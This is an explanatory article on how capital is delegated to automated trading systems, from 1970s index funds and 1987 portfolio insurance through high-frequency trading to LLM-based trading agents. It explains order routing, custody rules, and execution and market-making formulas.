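# Algorithmic Trading and AI-Managed Investment: Capital Already Delegated to Automated Systems

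## What it means to give a trading system control of money

In algorithmic trading, software sets the timing, price, size or routing of orders with little or no human action on each one. AI-managed investment is a looser term for funds and services in which software also helps choose what to own. Investors began handing over parts of this work in the 1970s, with index funds that buy whatever a published list contains. By late September 2026, the American broker Robinhood was offering all of its roughly 29 million customers trading agents that are built on large language models and take instructions in plain English (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

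The legal definitions are broad. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic when a computer sets individual parameters of an order, such as its timing or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Its *algorithmic trading* entry excludes only systems that pass orders along or handle paperwork. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, wrote in a February 2026 briefing that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Because the label fits nearly every professional, it reveals little about how much anyone has delegated, which is easier to see by following an order.

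### The path of one order

Suppose a saver wants to buy 100 shares of a company and will pay up to $50 for each. In her broker's app, she enters a limit order, which sets the worst price she will accept. The order goes to the broker, a firm that takes customers' orders to market, and the broker chooses where to send it, according to *Executing an Order*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Many people mistakenly assume that the app connects them directly to an exchange.

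The broker can send the order to an exchange or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell a stock at publicly quoted prices and earns the difference between them. Some market makers pay brokers for sending them orders, perhaps a penny or more per share. The broker can also fill the order from its own inventory and keep the difference itself. It must seek the best execution reasonably available, but the SEC's guide describes this as reviewing customers' orders in aggregate and periodically comparing venues, so no one at the firm has to consider these 100 shares individually. At many brokers, automated systems handle the orders.

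If the order reaches an exchange, it joins the order book, the exchange's running list of unfilled offers to buy and sell. If somebody is already offering 100 shares at $50 or less, the exchange's computers match the order with that offer immediately. Otherwise, the order waits for the market to reach its price, and even then its place in the queue matters, as Schwab's *Order routing* explains.

A matched trade commits the buyer to deliver cash and the seller to deliver shares, normally by the next business day in US markets. A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so that the trade completes even if one side goes bankrupt. It collects margin, a deposit against possible losses, from its members. For US shares, the clearing house is the National Securities Clearing Corporation, a subsidiary of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC).

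The clearing house also nets each day's trades before ownership changes hands, so a broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares of a company and sold 9,700 has to take delivery of only 300. DTCC's *Key advances in clearance and settlement* puts the average reduction at 98% of the value traded, although in its sample from late 2018 netting reduced $326 billion to $32 billion, which is 90%.

What remains goes to the Depository Trust Company, another DTCC subsidiary. DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing* describes how the depository holds securities for its members and moves them by changing entries in its books. Those members are typically banks and brokers, so the saver's name does not appear there. Her shares are held in "street name", which means they are registered under the depository's nominee, Cede. LawCast's *The U.S. Capital Markets Clearance And Settlement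 Process* traces Cede's origins. The depository credits the shares to her broker, which credits them to her. Her broker is acting as custodian, the institution that keeps assets safe for their owner. A large fund would normally use a bank.

Computers handled nearly every step after the saver pressed the button, but she still made the decisions that mattered most to her savings, including whether to cancel.

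### Four powers

An investor can keep or delegate each of four powers. The first is setting the objective, which covers what the money is for and how much risk is acceptable. The second is the investment decision, or what to own and how much. The third is execution, which means placing orders to carry out that decision. The fourth is stopping the system, whether by blocking a single trade or by shutting everything down.

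European law distinguishes between algorithms that make investment decisions and those that execute them. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment decision algorithm determines which instrument to buy or sell. An earlier draft, *RTS 6* (2015), describes an execution algorithm as one that operates after a person or machine has made that decision. The draft would have exempted an investment decision algorithm from testing only if humans executed its orders by non-automated means. Regulators were worried about what reaches the market, and a bad investment decision reaches it slowly when a person must place the order.

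The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* requires a firm to give a unique designation to any algorithm that makes an investment decision, and to include that designation in its report of the trade. This applies when the firm trades for itself or has a client's mandate to trade at its own discretion. If the client picked the stock, the firm does not report an algorithm as the investment decision-maker, even if algorithms then helped to buy it.

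Six kinds of system come up again and again in this history, and they hold quite different bundles of power.

Among trading systems, an execution algorithm has the least control over money. A fund manager decides what to sell and why, and sets an order such as 500,000 shares by the close of trading. The software then splits the order into small pieces so that the sale moves the price less.

It is debatable whether software makes the investment decisions in an index fund. No manager picks the stocks, but the fund copies an index whose rules people write, and for the S&P 500 a committee chooses the members. A quantitative fund is a much clearer case of software making the decisions, because its positions come mainly from models rather than a manager's case-by-case judgement. Its staff choose the goal, build the models and can override them, but on an ordinary day no person decides whether to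 own each stock.

A high-frequency market maker is harder to classify. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading by firms that send large numbers of orders at very high speed and hold positions briefly. The software determines each purchase, so formally it makes investment decisions. But the firm doesn't want to keep the shares for long, and holds them only as a by-product of quoting prices. Because the software trades faster than people can react, part of the power to stop it must also be automatic.

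A robo-adviser follows rules to build and rebalance a client's portfolio, based on the client's answers to a questionnaire about goals and tolerance for loss. Typically, the firm's staff choose the available funds in advance, and the software has little discretion.

An AI trading agent, a system built on a large language model that can research, decide and place trades, has no fixed place in this scheme. Its place depends on what the user tells it to do, and can change from one instruction to the next in the same account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests, among other instructions, buying $100 of a named stock whenever it falls 2% or more in a day. An agent following that instruction is an execution algorithm with an easier-to-use interface. Another suggestion is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which hands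 almost all of the investment decision to the agent.

| System | Objective | Investment decision | Execution | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | People | People | Software | People, with automatic limits |
| Index fund | People | Index rules that people write | People and software | People |
| Quantitative fund | People | Mostly software | Mostly software | People, with automatic limits |
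| High-frequency market maker | People | Software, within limits | Software | Software first, then people |
| Robo-adviser | Client, through a questionnaire | Software, from a menu people chose | Software | Client or firm |
| AI trading agent | User, in plain language | User or software, depending on the instruction | Software | User, by approving trades or disabling the agent |

People hold the first power in every row, at least formally, though this is less certain in the last row. Robinhood's agents can run a standing instruction, which the company calls a Loop, overnight to "look for opportunities while you sleep", as Roberts quotes the firm. A user who asks for opportunities has not specified the acceptable risk, the time period, or what would count as failure. The agent cannot place an order until those gaps are filled, and in practice the model's own defaults will fill them.

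*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) rates each system's "autonomy depth" on a single scale from 0 to 1, according to how far it can act without human intervention. The paper also separates what a system recommends from what it does. If *D* is the recommendation, the realised action is *q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*), where *A* is autonomy depth, *S* is how well supervisors can observe and control the system, and Λ represents all the approval rules and limits between recommendation and action. The formula is a sketch with no estimates behind it, but the separation is useful because two systems with identical recommendations can differ greatly in how fast and on what scale they reach the market. The single autonomy score is less useful, because an execution algorithm that sends thousands of orders without asking anyone would score high even though it has no influence over what its client owns.

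Users' power to stop a trading system also varies. The strongest form is approval beforehand, which Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises as the default setting for its agents, though users can turn it off. Users can also disable an agent instantly, as Robinhood (2026) promised when it launched the first version in May. Yet the company's disclosures warn that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. These statements are compatible because disabling an agent prevents its next trade but doesn't reverse earlier ones. The user must still keep the shares it already bought or sell them at the price available at that point.

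### Directing capital and owning it

None of the four powers makes the software an owner. When a quantitative fund's model buys a stock, the fund owns it on behalf of its investors, a custodian holds it, and the gains and losses, after the manager's fee, belong to the investors. A market maker's software directs the firm's own money, so the profit goes to the firm's owners. Gong (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, where the legal principal remains a human or an institution and only the operational action passes to the software.

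US law enforces the separation through custody rules. *17 CFR § 275.206(4)–2* (2011) makes it an offence for an investment adviser to have custody of clients' money unless a qualified custodian, usually a bank or a broker, keeps it in an account under the client's name or in one that contains only clients' assets. The adviser must generally also submit to surprise examinations by an independent accountant.

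The definition of custody therefore matters, and SEC staff interpreted it strictly in *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2017), a letter to the advisers' trade association named after the statute. The association had asked about a common arrangement in which a client signs a standing instruction that lets the adviser send money to a third party the client has chosen. The staff concluded that an adviser who merely follows such an instruction still has custody, because anyone who can dispose of client assets "for any purpose other than authorized trading" has access to them. They waived the surprise examination only on certain conditions, including that the adviser cannot change who receives the money.

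So the law distinguishes permission to trade from permission to withdraw, though the boundary between them is not entirely settled. *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the SEC proposed changes meant to ensure that advisers can trade at their own discretion without triggering the custody requirements. The same package would let advisers act as custodians of clients' crypto-assets in limited circumstances, according to *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026). In those cases, the same adviser could both direct the trading of a client's crypto-assets and hold them.

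Brokers limit the permissions they give AI agents in a similar way. An outside agent that a customer connects to Robinhood can read the details of all the customer's accounts but trade in only one, which the customer funds separately. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for viewing a portfolio and for simulating, placing and cancelling share orders. It lists no tool for moving cash out, though the list is not exhaustive.

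This protects the customer from the most direct form of theft but from very little else. An agent that can only trade can still lose the whole account by trading badly, as Robinhood tells its customers. A criminal who gained control of the agent could also steal money without making a withdrawal, by having it buy a thinly traded stock from an accomplice at a vastly inflated price. Robinhood's terms assign all risk from the agent's trades to the customer, but Roberts considers it unclear who would actually be legally liable.

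### Share of trading and share of wealth

Statistics about how much of the market is automated also obscure ownership, because a share of trading volume is not the same as a share of assets.

A market maker that turns over a $10 million inventory 200 times a day buys $2 billion of shares daily and sells about as much. Over 250 trading days, it buys $500 billion of shares. A $1 billion fund with annual turnover of 5% buys $50 million of shares in a year. The market maker therefore buys 10,000 times as much as the fund with one hundredth of the capital. If these two were the only buyers in a market, the market maker would account for 99.99% of the volume and 1% of the assets.

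The market maker has sold almost everything it bought, so it has little left to settle after the clearing house nets its trades. The fund buys far less than the market maker but holds on to what it buys.

Volume is the better guide to who sets prices from minute to minute and how quickly a faulty program could do damage, while assets better show whose savings depend on a system's choices. Treating one measure as the other is misleading. Volume can also mislead because every trade has two sides. A market maker that takes one side of half of all trades is involved in 50% of them but accounts for only 25% of the combined buying and selling.

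Algorithmic trading volume also doesn't indicate which power the software held. A pension fund whose managers choose every share themselves still adds to that volume whenever their broker uses an algorithm to execute the trades.

Robinhood's early figures on AI agents don't show how much money the agents control. The company told Roberts that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents through the technical version it released in May, and that agents were transacting on its platform nearly 30 million times a day. If those accounts produced all of that activity, each would average about 200 transactions a day, so the count may include more than completed trades. If the average account held $500, 150,000 accounts would hold $75 million, less than a tenth the size of the slow-moving fund above.

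## 1971 to 1987: index funds, program trading and portfolio insurance

The first funds to run by rule were slow-moving. In July 1971 the San Francisco bank Wells Fargo invested $6 million from the pension fund of Samsonite, the luggage maker, in what was arguably the first index fund, according to Dimensional's *Remembering John “Mac” McQuown, Whose Curiosity Drove a Life of Innovation*. The head of the bank had hired the fund's designer, John McQuown, after hearing him talk at an IBM conference about picking stocks with computers, according to Financial History (2022). McQuown's fund held roughly 1,500 New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stocks in equal amounts rather than picking among them.

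According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the idea owed a lot to the University of Chicago, whose finance professors, including Eugene Fama, advised Wells Fargo. Others at the bank hated it. In InvestmentNews' *The secret history of index mutual funds*, McQuown recalls a sceptic who could not believe, after everything the bank had spent on analysts, that "all we really need to do is buy the S&P 500".

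Holding equal amounts of each stock turned out to be a bad choice. Whenever one stock rose more than another, the bank had to sell a little of the winners and buy a little of the losers across the whole list to make the holdings equal again. InvestmentNews describes the tracking as a nightmare. A fund that weights each company by its total market value avoids most of this work, because its holdings stay in proportion to the index as prices move. It trades mainly when investors add or withdraw money, or when companies join or leave the index. In 1976 John Bogle of Vanguard launched the first index mutual fund, which ordinary savers could buy.

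An index fund weighted by market value does not need to trade when the whole market falls. The next rules to attract large sums called for trades in response to price changes, and following them required a way to trade the whole market at once.

### Trading in baskets

In 1982 exchanges began trading stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. These let an investor sell the whole index in one transaction without trading any shares. In 1984 the NYSE introduced SuperDot, which let investors sell a basket of stocks quickly (Shiller 1988, *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*). SuperDot was part of the exchange's electronic order-routing system, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT).

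DOT automated little beyond the delivery of orders. Mechanical printers at the trading posts printed the orders, and a specialist, the single dealer responsible for each stock, still made the market. These details come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the 1987 crash and is usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady.

Traders used the term "program trading" for buying or selling whole baskets of shares by such means. One common form was index arbitrage. If a basket of stocks costs $100 in New York while futures on the same basket trade in Chicago at $98, and the two prices should be equal, an arbitrageur can buy the futures, sell the stocks and earn $2 when the prices converge. These trades push the futures price up and stock prices down, so heavy selling in Chicago spreads to New York within minutes. On a typical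 day in 1987, the index futures traded in Chicago represented about twice the value of the shares traded on the NYSE.

### Portfolio insurance

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the exercise price, until a set date. A pension fund that buys a put on stocks it owns limits its losses but keeps the gains if prices rise. But the puts that exchanges offered in the 1980s suited pension funds badly. According to Abken's *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, they lasted nine months at most, came with only a few exercise prices, and included a right of early exercise that raised their cost.

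Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, used a result from option theory to develop a substitute for buying put options. A fund can reproduce a put's payoff by shifting the right amounts of money between stocks and cash at the right times.

Suppose an index stands at $100 and will rise or fall by $10 in each of two periods, and cash earns no interest. A fund wants to finish with the value of the index or $100, whichever is higher. It starts with $105, spends $50 on half a unit of the index and keeps $55 in cash. If the index falls to $90, the fund has $45 + $55 = $100, so it sells its half unit and holds only cash. If the index rises to $110, the fund has $110, and it spends its $55 in cash on another half unit. It then finishes with $120 if the index rises again and $100 if it falls back. A unit of the index plus a put with an exercise price of $100 would pay the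 same in every case. The put is therefore worth $5, and the fund has replicated it by trading the index instead of buying the put from someone else.

With many small steps in place of two, the recipe becomes the formula that Abken gives:

*S* + *P* = *S* · *N*₁ + *K* · *DF* · *N*₂

The left side shows the position the fund wants, with the index at price *S* and a put at price *P*. The right side shows what the fund holds, *S* · *N*₁ in stocks and *K* · *DF* · *N*₂ in Treasury bills, where *K* is the put's exercise price and *DF* discounts it to today's money. *N*₁ and *N*₂ are fractions that depend on the index level, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility of the index. As the index falls, *N*₁ shrinks, and the fund must sell stocks. Every input on the right side is observable except volatility, which somebody has to estimate.

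A simpler version needs no option theory at all. Perold and Sharpe (1988), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, compared several such rules, including one that sets the stock holding at a fixed multiple *m* of the "cushion", the amount by which the fund's assets exceed a floor:

stock = *m* × (assets − floor)

A $100 million portfolio with a floor of $90 million has a cushion of $10 million. With a multiple of 5, the fund holds $50 million in stock. If the market falls 10%, the stock is worth $45 million and the cushion shrinks to $5 million. The fund can now hold only $25 million in stock, so it sells $20 million.

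| $ million | Stock | Cash | Total | Cushion | Stock allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Market falls 10% | 45 | 50 | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| Fund sells 20 | 25 | 70 | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| Market falls another 10% | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Fund sells 10 | 12.5 | 80 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The fund stays above its floor as long as it can trade while the market falls. Perold and Sharpe show that it drops below the floor only if the market falls by more than 1/*m* before the fund has sold anything. With a multiple of 5, that is a fall of more than 20%.

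Under portfolio insurance, the client chose the floor, a formula determined how much stock to own, and people placed the orders, often by telephone. Most insurers sold futures because it was quicker and cheaper than selling shares, and several large ones had no authority to trade their clients' shares. That restriction presumably made clients feel safer, but it also sent most of the selling into the futures market.

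Assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, to between $60 billion and $90 billion by the Brady Commission's estimate, or around 2% of the US stock market. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, recalls running programs for Chrysler, Ford and Gillette when the strategy seemed to be at the leading edge of finance. Pension funds that bought the protection typically put more of their money into stocks, because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

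### 19 October 1987

The previous Wednesday, the government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. The same day, members of a House committee filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, had lost more than 250 points, or about 10%.

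The commission found that a typical insurance model called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. On $60 billion of insured assets, that meant at least $12 billion of sales, but insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One client had followed every instruction, and over the weekend its adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders understood the formulas and could see that the insurers were behind on their selling, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

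On Monday morning, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that many specialists did not open trading in their stocks for the first hour. The published indices still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures looked far cheaper than the shares. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell stock to profit from the gap, but most of that gap came from the outdated prices. When the stocks opened much lower, the arbitrageurs rushed to buy futures to cover their sales, and the market rallied for about an hour.

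Insurance selling then overwhelmed the rally. One institution sold thirteen baskets of shares worth almost $100 million each, stopping at about 2 p.m. In Los Angeles, the trader at Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, the professors' firm, had a telephone receiver in each hand. "I'm getting behind," he told Leland, according to Financial History (2018). In Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government, Leland recalled the trader also saying that if he placed all the orders he was supposed to, the futures market would go to zero. His colleagues advised him to hold back.

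By then the exchange's printers could not keep up with the orders coming through DOT. Arbitrageurs could no longer count on selling their baskets at the prices they saw, so they withdrew, and their trades no longer kept futures and share prices in line. Futures fell to 20 index points below the shares. That gap deterred stock buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. It closed down 508 points, or 22.6%, at 1,738. The S&P 500 futures fell 29%.

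A fund with a multiple of 5 that failed to sell anything during that day would have ended it with $88.7 million, below its $90 million floor. But Rubinstein (1988) reported in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that most programs stayed above their minimum returns, though many performed worse than clients had expected.

### How much the insurers caused

The Brady Commission said that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" played a central part in the crash. On the NYSE, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares traded. In Chicago, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of stock, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Their formulas had called for $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over those few days.

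Rubinstein estimated that portfolio insurers accounted for perhaps 12% of the day's selling, measured as the dollar change in net sold positions. He thought their selling was unlikely to have been decisive compared with the trade and budget deficits, the falling dollar and fears about the market system itself. Much of the difference between 12% and 40% comes from the choice of denominator. The 40% figure excludes market makers' trades, and including them lowers the insurers' share of futures volume to about 21%. Their share across both markets was about 15%.

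These percentages are of limited use because they don't distinguish buying from selling. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures that day and bought only $113 million. The investors the commission classed as "trading-oriented" sold $2.6 billion and bought $4.5 billion. A seller who accounts for 15% of the volume and will accept any price can push prices down a long way if other investors' buying and selling roughly balance.

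Tuesday's events partly isolated the effect of the insurers' selling. Futures trading stopped at 12:15 p.m., which cut off most of the insurers, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened shortly after 1 p.m., the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The insurers' absence may not explain the whole rally, because the halt also removed the alarming discount on futures from traders' screens and left anyone who wanted to buy the market with only shares to buy.

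The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, argued that a cascade of portfolio insurance and arbitrage could explain at most a brief technical realignment of prices (CFTC, 1988). Its final report, quoted in *Chairman Ruder's Responses*, blamed the crash on "a massive change in investors' perceptions". Shiller's survey of investors just after the crash lends this some support. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days beforehand. Only 5.5% of institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling after losses. Shiller suspected that many insured funds would have sold even without a formula.

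The strongest evidence against the commission's account came from other countries. *The International Crash of October 1987* (Roll, 1988) compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. Portfolio insurance was mainly an American product, yet the US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency. Several Asian markets fell sharply on 19 October before New York opened. Countries with computer-directed trading had somewhat smaller falls on average.

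That last result is weaker than it looks, since computer-directed trading is a much broader category than portfolio insurance, and 23 countries make a small sample. The best predictor of how far a country's market fell was how strongly it had followed the world index in earlier years. This explains why some markets fell further than others, but not why the world index fell. New York's drop the week before, when portfolio insurers were already selling heavily, could have contributed. Even so, Roll's comparison makes it very hard to argue that a 20% fall required portfolio insurance. There is much better evidence that the insurers affected the speed and disorder of the American decline than that they affected its eventual size.

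Six months after the crash, in *Comments on the Market Crash*, Leland and Rubinstein, the inventors of portfolio insurance, found both a panic and selling by a few large traders plausible explanations, and thought that either would force economists to reject the standard model of markets. By 2011 Leland had gone further, writing in the Foresight review that insurance selling could have produced the whole 20% fall without much change in the economy. He also described the strategy as an early example of algorithmic trading.

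### A rule that many funds follow

His argument rests partly on a model he built with Gerard Gennotte in 1990. If insured assets make up 5% of the market and nobody else knows that their owners will have to sell, the model allows a 30% crash. If everybody knows, prices fall by 1%, according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*. An investor who sees heavy selling and can't tell that a formula is causing it may reasonably suspect bad news and not buy. The insured share in 1987 was about half what the model assumes, so the 30% figure illustrates the mechanism rather than estimating the actual fall.

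Portfolio insurance had passed every test that a single fund could run. The formula was correct if trading costs stayed low and prices moved without jumps, and Rubinstein acknowledged that the crash had broken both conditions. A fund selling $20 million of futures was too small to affect either condition, but once $60 billion or more followed similar formulas, both depended on the insurers' own behaviour. The Brady Commission called the result an "illusion of liquidity", because each fund had assumed it could sell quickly, but "everyone showed up on the same side of the market at once".

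One natural buyer for the stock that portfolio insurers sell is a fund that keeps a constant 60% of its money in stocks, since it must buy more after a fall. But Perold and Sharpe calculate that such a fund, with $100, buys only $2.40 of stock after a 10% drop, whereas the insured portfolio above sells $20 for every $100. Absorbing the sales from $1 of insured money therefore takes more than $8 in constant-mix funds. The American market easily had enough of this money in 1987, but few of its owners were ready to buy within the hour.

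If funds had bought real put options, the rising price of puts would have given some warning of how many wanted protection, and some funds would have decided to do without. Portfolio insurance imitated puts with a trading formula, so there was no such price. One proposal after the crash, "sunshine trading", would have had insurers advertise their orders in advance, so that buyers could prepare and would know that the selling wasn't based on secret bad news. The Brady Commission recommended circuit breakers, which are pauses in trading coordinated across the stock and futures markets. Rubinstein expected funds to move from formulas to exchange-traded options, whose sellers have agreed to provide the insurance.

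## 1988 to 2007: electronic markets and the rise of high-frequency trading

The NYSE floor could not keep up with its orders in October 1987, but specialists continued to run it for most of the next two decades. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes clerks in 2002 who typed from open to close and barely kept pace with the trades and quotes they had to enter. The exchange then had a market share of about 80%, and specialists executed most trades by hand.

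Electronic venues were growing alongside the trading floor. In 1998 the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, which let these venues match buyers and sellers while registering as brokers, under lighter rules than exchanges faced. Computers on these venues rank orders by price and then by time of arrival. Trading floors had followed versions of the same rule, but computers apply it exactly, so if two traders offer the same price, the one whose order arrives a millionth of a second earlier trades first.

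By April 2001, US stock markets had switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to quoting them in cents. The smallest possible gap between the best buying and selling prices fell from 6.25 cents to 1 cent, which reduced the income of dealers who relied on that gap. A trader could now get ahead of existing buy orders by bidding one cent more per share. Fewer shares were also available at the best price, so a fund with a large order had to spread it over more prices or more time.

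The SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005 and phased in its main trading rule during 2007. Rule 611 bars a venue from executing an order at a worse price than another venue is displaying. It protects only quotes that traders can access immediately and automatically, so the NYSE had to automate or let rival venues ignore its prices. Even a new, obscure exchange could now attract orders by displaying the best quote. Each stock traded on many venues, and when its price moved on one, the quotes on the others were briefly out of date, so traders could profit if they were fast enough to act on those quotes before they changed.

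Fast trading also grew in Europe, which never had an equivalent of Rule 611, so the rule's influence is easy to overstate. The SEC's *Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)* (2026) would abolish the rule to cut costs and leave more to competition.

In early 2001, the average large stock generated about 35 electronic messages a minute on the NYSE's systems, counting orders, cancellations and trade reports. By the end of 2005 it generated about 250, and the dollar volume per message had fallen from about $7,000 to $1,100.

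### Execution algorithms

Before execution algorithms, a pension fund that wanted 30,000 shares of IBM could ask a broker to find a seller for the whole block, or it could hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time without revealing the size of the order. Execution algorithms automate the second method.

The simplest kind follows the market's usual pattern of volume. To sell *X* shares in a day, it sells in each interval

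shares sold = *X* × (expected volume in the interval ÷ expected volume in the day)

The aim is to get close to the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all the day's trades, weighted by size. VWAP is a convenient benchmark for judging a broker, but the schedule does not account for the risk that the price will fall before the fund has finished selling.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, put that danger into the calculation. A fund that sells everything at once pays a high but known cost, because its own selling pushes the price down. A fund that sells equal amounts over the whole period pays the least on average, but its proceeds depend heavily on where the market goes in the meantime. For any schedule *x*, let *E*(*x*) be the expected cost of trading and *V*(*x*) the variance of that cost. The trader picks the schedule that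 minimises

*E*(*x*) + *λV*(*x*)

where *λ* is the trader's aversion to risk. If price impact is proportional to the speed of selling, the number of shares the fund should still hold at time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = *X* · sinh(*κ*(*T* − *t*)) / sinh(*κT*), with *κ* ≈ √(*λσ*²/*η*)

Here *T* is the deadline, *σ* is the stock's volatility, and *η* measures how strongly the speed of selling temporarily depresses the price. Sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows almost exponentially for large values. A higher *κ* means selling more at the start.

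The table shows three schedules for selling 500,000 shares over five hours. The volume-weighted column is based on an assumed 30%, 18%, 12%, 15% and 25% of trading in successive hours, and the last column uses a *κ* of 0.5 per hour.

| Hour | Equal amounts | Volume-weighted | Almgren-Chriss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 124,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 79,000 |
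| 4 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 54,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 125,000 | 43,000 |

If volatility doubled, *κ* would double too, and the fund would sell about 316,000 shares in the first hour.

The portfolio insurers' formulas had left out the effect of the insurers' own selling on prices. Almgren and Chriss's formula balances that effect against the risk that the price will move before the trader finishes, but it covers only one trader's orders. It does not include other funds selling the same stock on the same schedule.

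The trader can work out the whole schedule before the first sale, because the model assumes that past price moves don't help predict future ones. Almgren and Chriss advised traders to keep watching the market and to change course if an unexpected event changed the stock's behaviour. Commercial algorithms had more discretion over details, such as when to wait for a better price and how to vary the size of each order. The trader still set the deadline and decided how much risk to accept, but usually nobody looked at the individual orders.

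### Market making

A high-frequency market maker's software might offer to buy a stock at $50.00 and sell it at $50.01. The firm earns half a cent a share on each trade if the midpoint, $50.005, then doesn't change.

Sometimes the price doesn't stay put, because the other side knew something. If the firm trades 10,000 shares in a morning, 8,000 of them with uninformed traders, it earns $40 on those. On the other 2,000 the price moves 2 cents against it, so it loses 1.5 cents a share, or $30. That leaves $10 before exchange fees. More generally:

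profit per share = half the spread − (informed share of trades × price move)

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1 cents. If informed traders accounted for a quarter of the shares, the profit would be zero. Above a quarter, the firm would have to widen its spread, and uninformed traders would pay for its losses. Economists call this problem adverse selection.

The informed trader may simply have seen a price change in Chicago a millisecond before the market maker did. A fast enough market maker can cancel its old quote first, which reduces its losses and lets it quote a narrower spread. Other firms can use the same speed to trade against the old quote before the market maker cancels it. Most of the debate about HFT is about the balance between these two uses of speed.

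In an early study, Menkveld examined one large high-frequency trader on two European exchanges in 2007 and 2008, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. The firm made an average of 1,397 trades a day in each stock and avoided large or overnight positions. Spreads fell 20–30% when it arrived, though the timing alone doesn't show that the firm caused the drop.

In a firm like this, people build the pricing model, choose the stocks and limit how much inventory the software may hold. The 1,397 trades in a single stock average one every 22 seconds over an eight-and-a-half-hour day, and the software revises its quotes far more often than it trades. If a person had to approve each quote, it would be out of date by the time it was approved.

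### Statistical arbitrage

In statistical arbitrage, software also makes the investment decision, betting that unusual price patterns will fade. For example, the shares of two similar oil companies might normally trade at the same price. If Company A rises to $52 while Company B stays at $50, a fund borrows 1,000 shares of A, sells them for $52,000 (a short sale), and uses the money to buy 1,040 shares of B. If both prices converge at $51, the fund makes $1,000 on A and $1,040 on B. If both shares instead fall 10% with the market, the fund's $5,200 gain on A offsets its $5,200 loss on B. The main risk is that A rose for a good reason, such as an oil discovery, and keeps rising.

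A reversal strategy extends the idea to hundreds or thousands of stocks. Each day the software buys the stocks that have recently fallen most and sells short those that have risen most. The premise is that part of each move came from a large order rather than news. Reversal funds therefore earn some of their profit from the price impact that execution algorithms try to minimise.

The edge on each bet can be tiny. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) cites Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the quantitative firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying the firm was right 50.75% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 independent bets of $1 make $150 on average, with a standard deviation of about $100, so a loss is quite possible. A million bets make $15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only $1,000. The calculation works only if the bets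 are independent, which was not the case in August 2007.

Some of these positions lasted for days, which left time for human approval, but a manager had little basis for approving or rejecting a single bet with a 50.75% chance of success. People chose the patterns to exploit, the size of the positions and the amount of borrowing, and could judge the results only across many trades.

### Effects on trading costs

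Trading became much cheaper as algorithms spread, but pricing in pennies and competition between venues arrived in the same period. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Hendershott and colleagues used the NYSE's replacement of clerks who typed in the best quotes with software that updated them automatically. The exchange switched six stocks on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had automatic quotes with stocks that did not yet have them. Their sample covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003.

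Message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50%, which suggests that algorithms responded strongly to the faster information. For the largest companies, the quoted half-spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an average of 5.31 over 2001–2005. The effective half-spread, which is based on the prices traders actually got, narrowed by 0.17 basis points. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the researchers calculated that even large traders benefited overall. For smaller companies, they found no clear effect in their main test.

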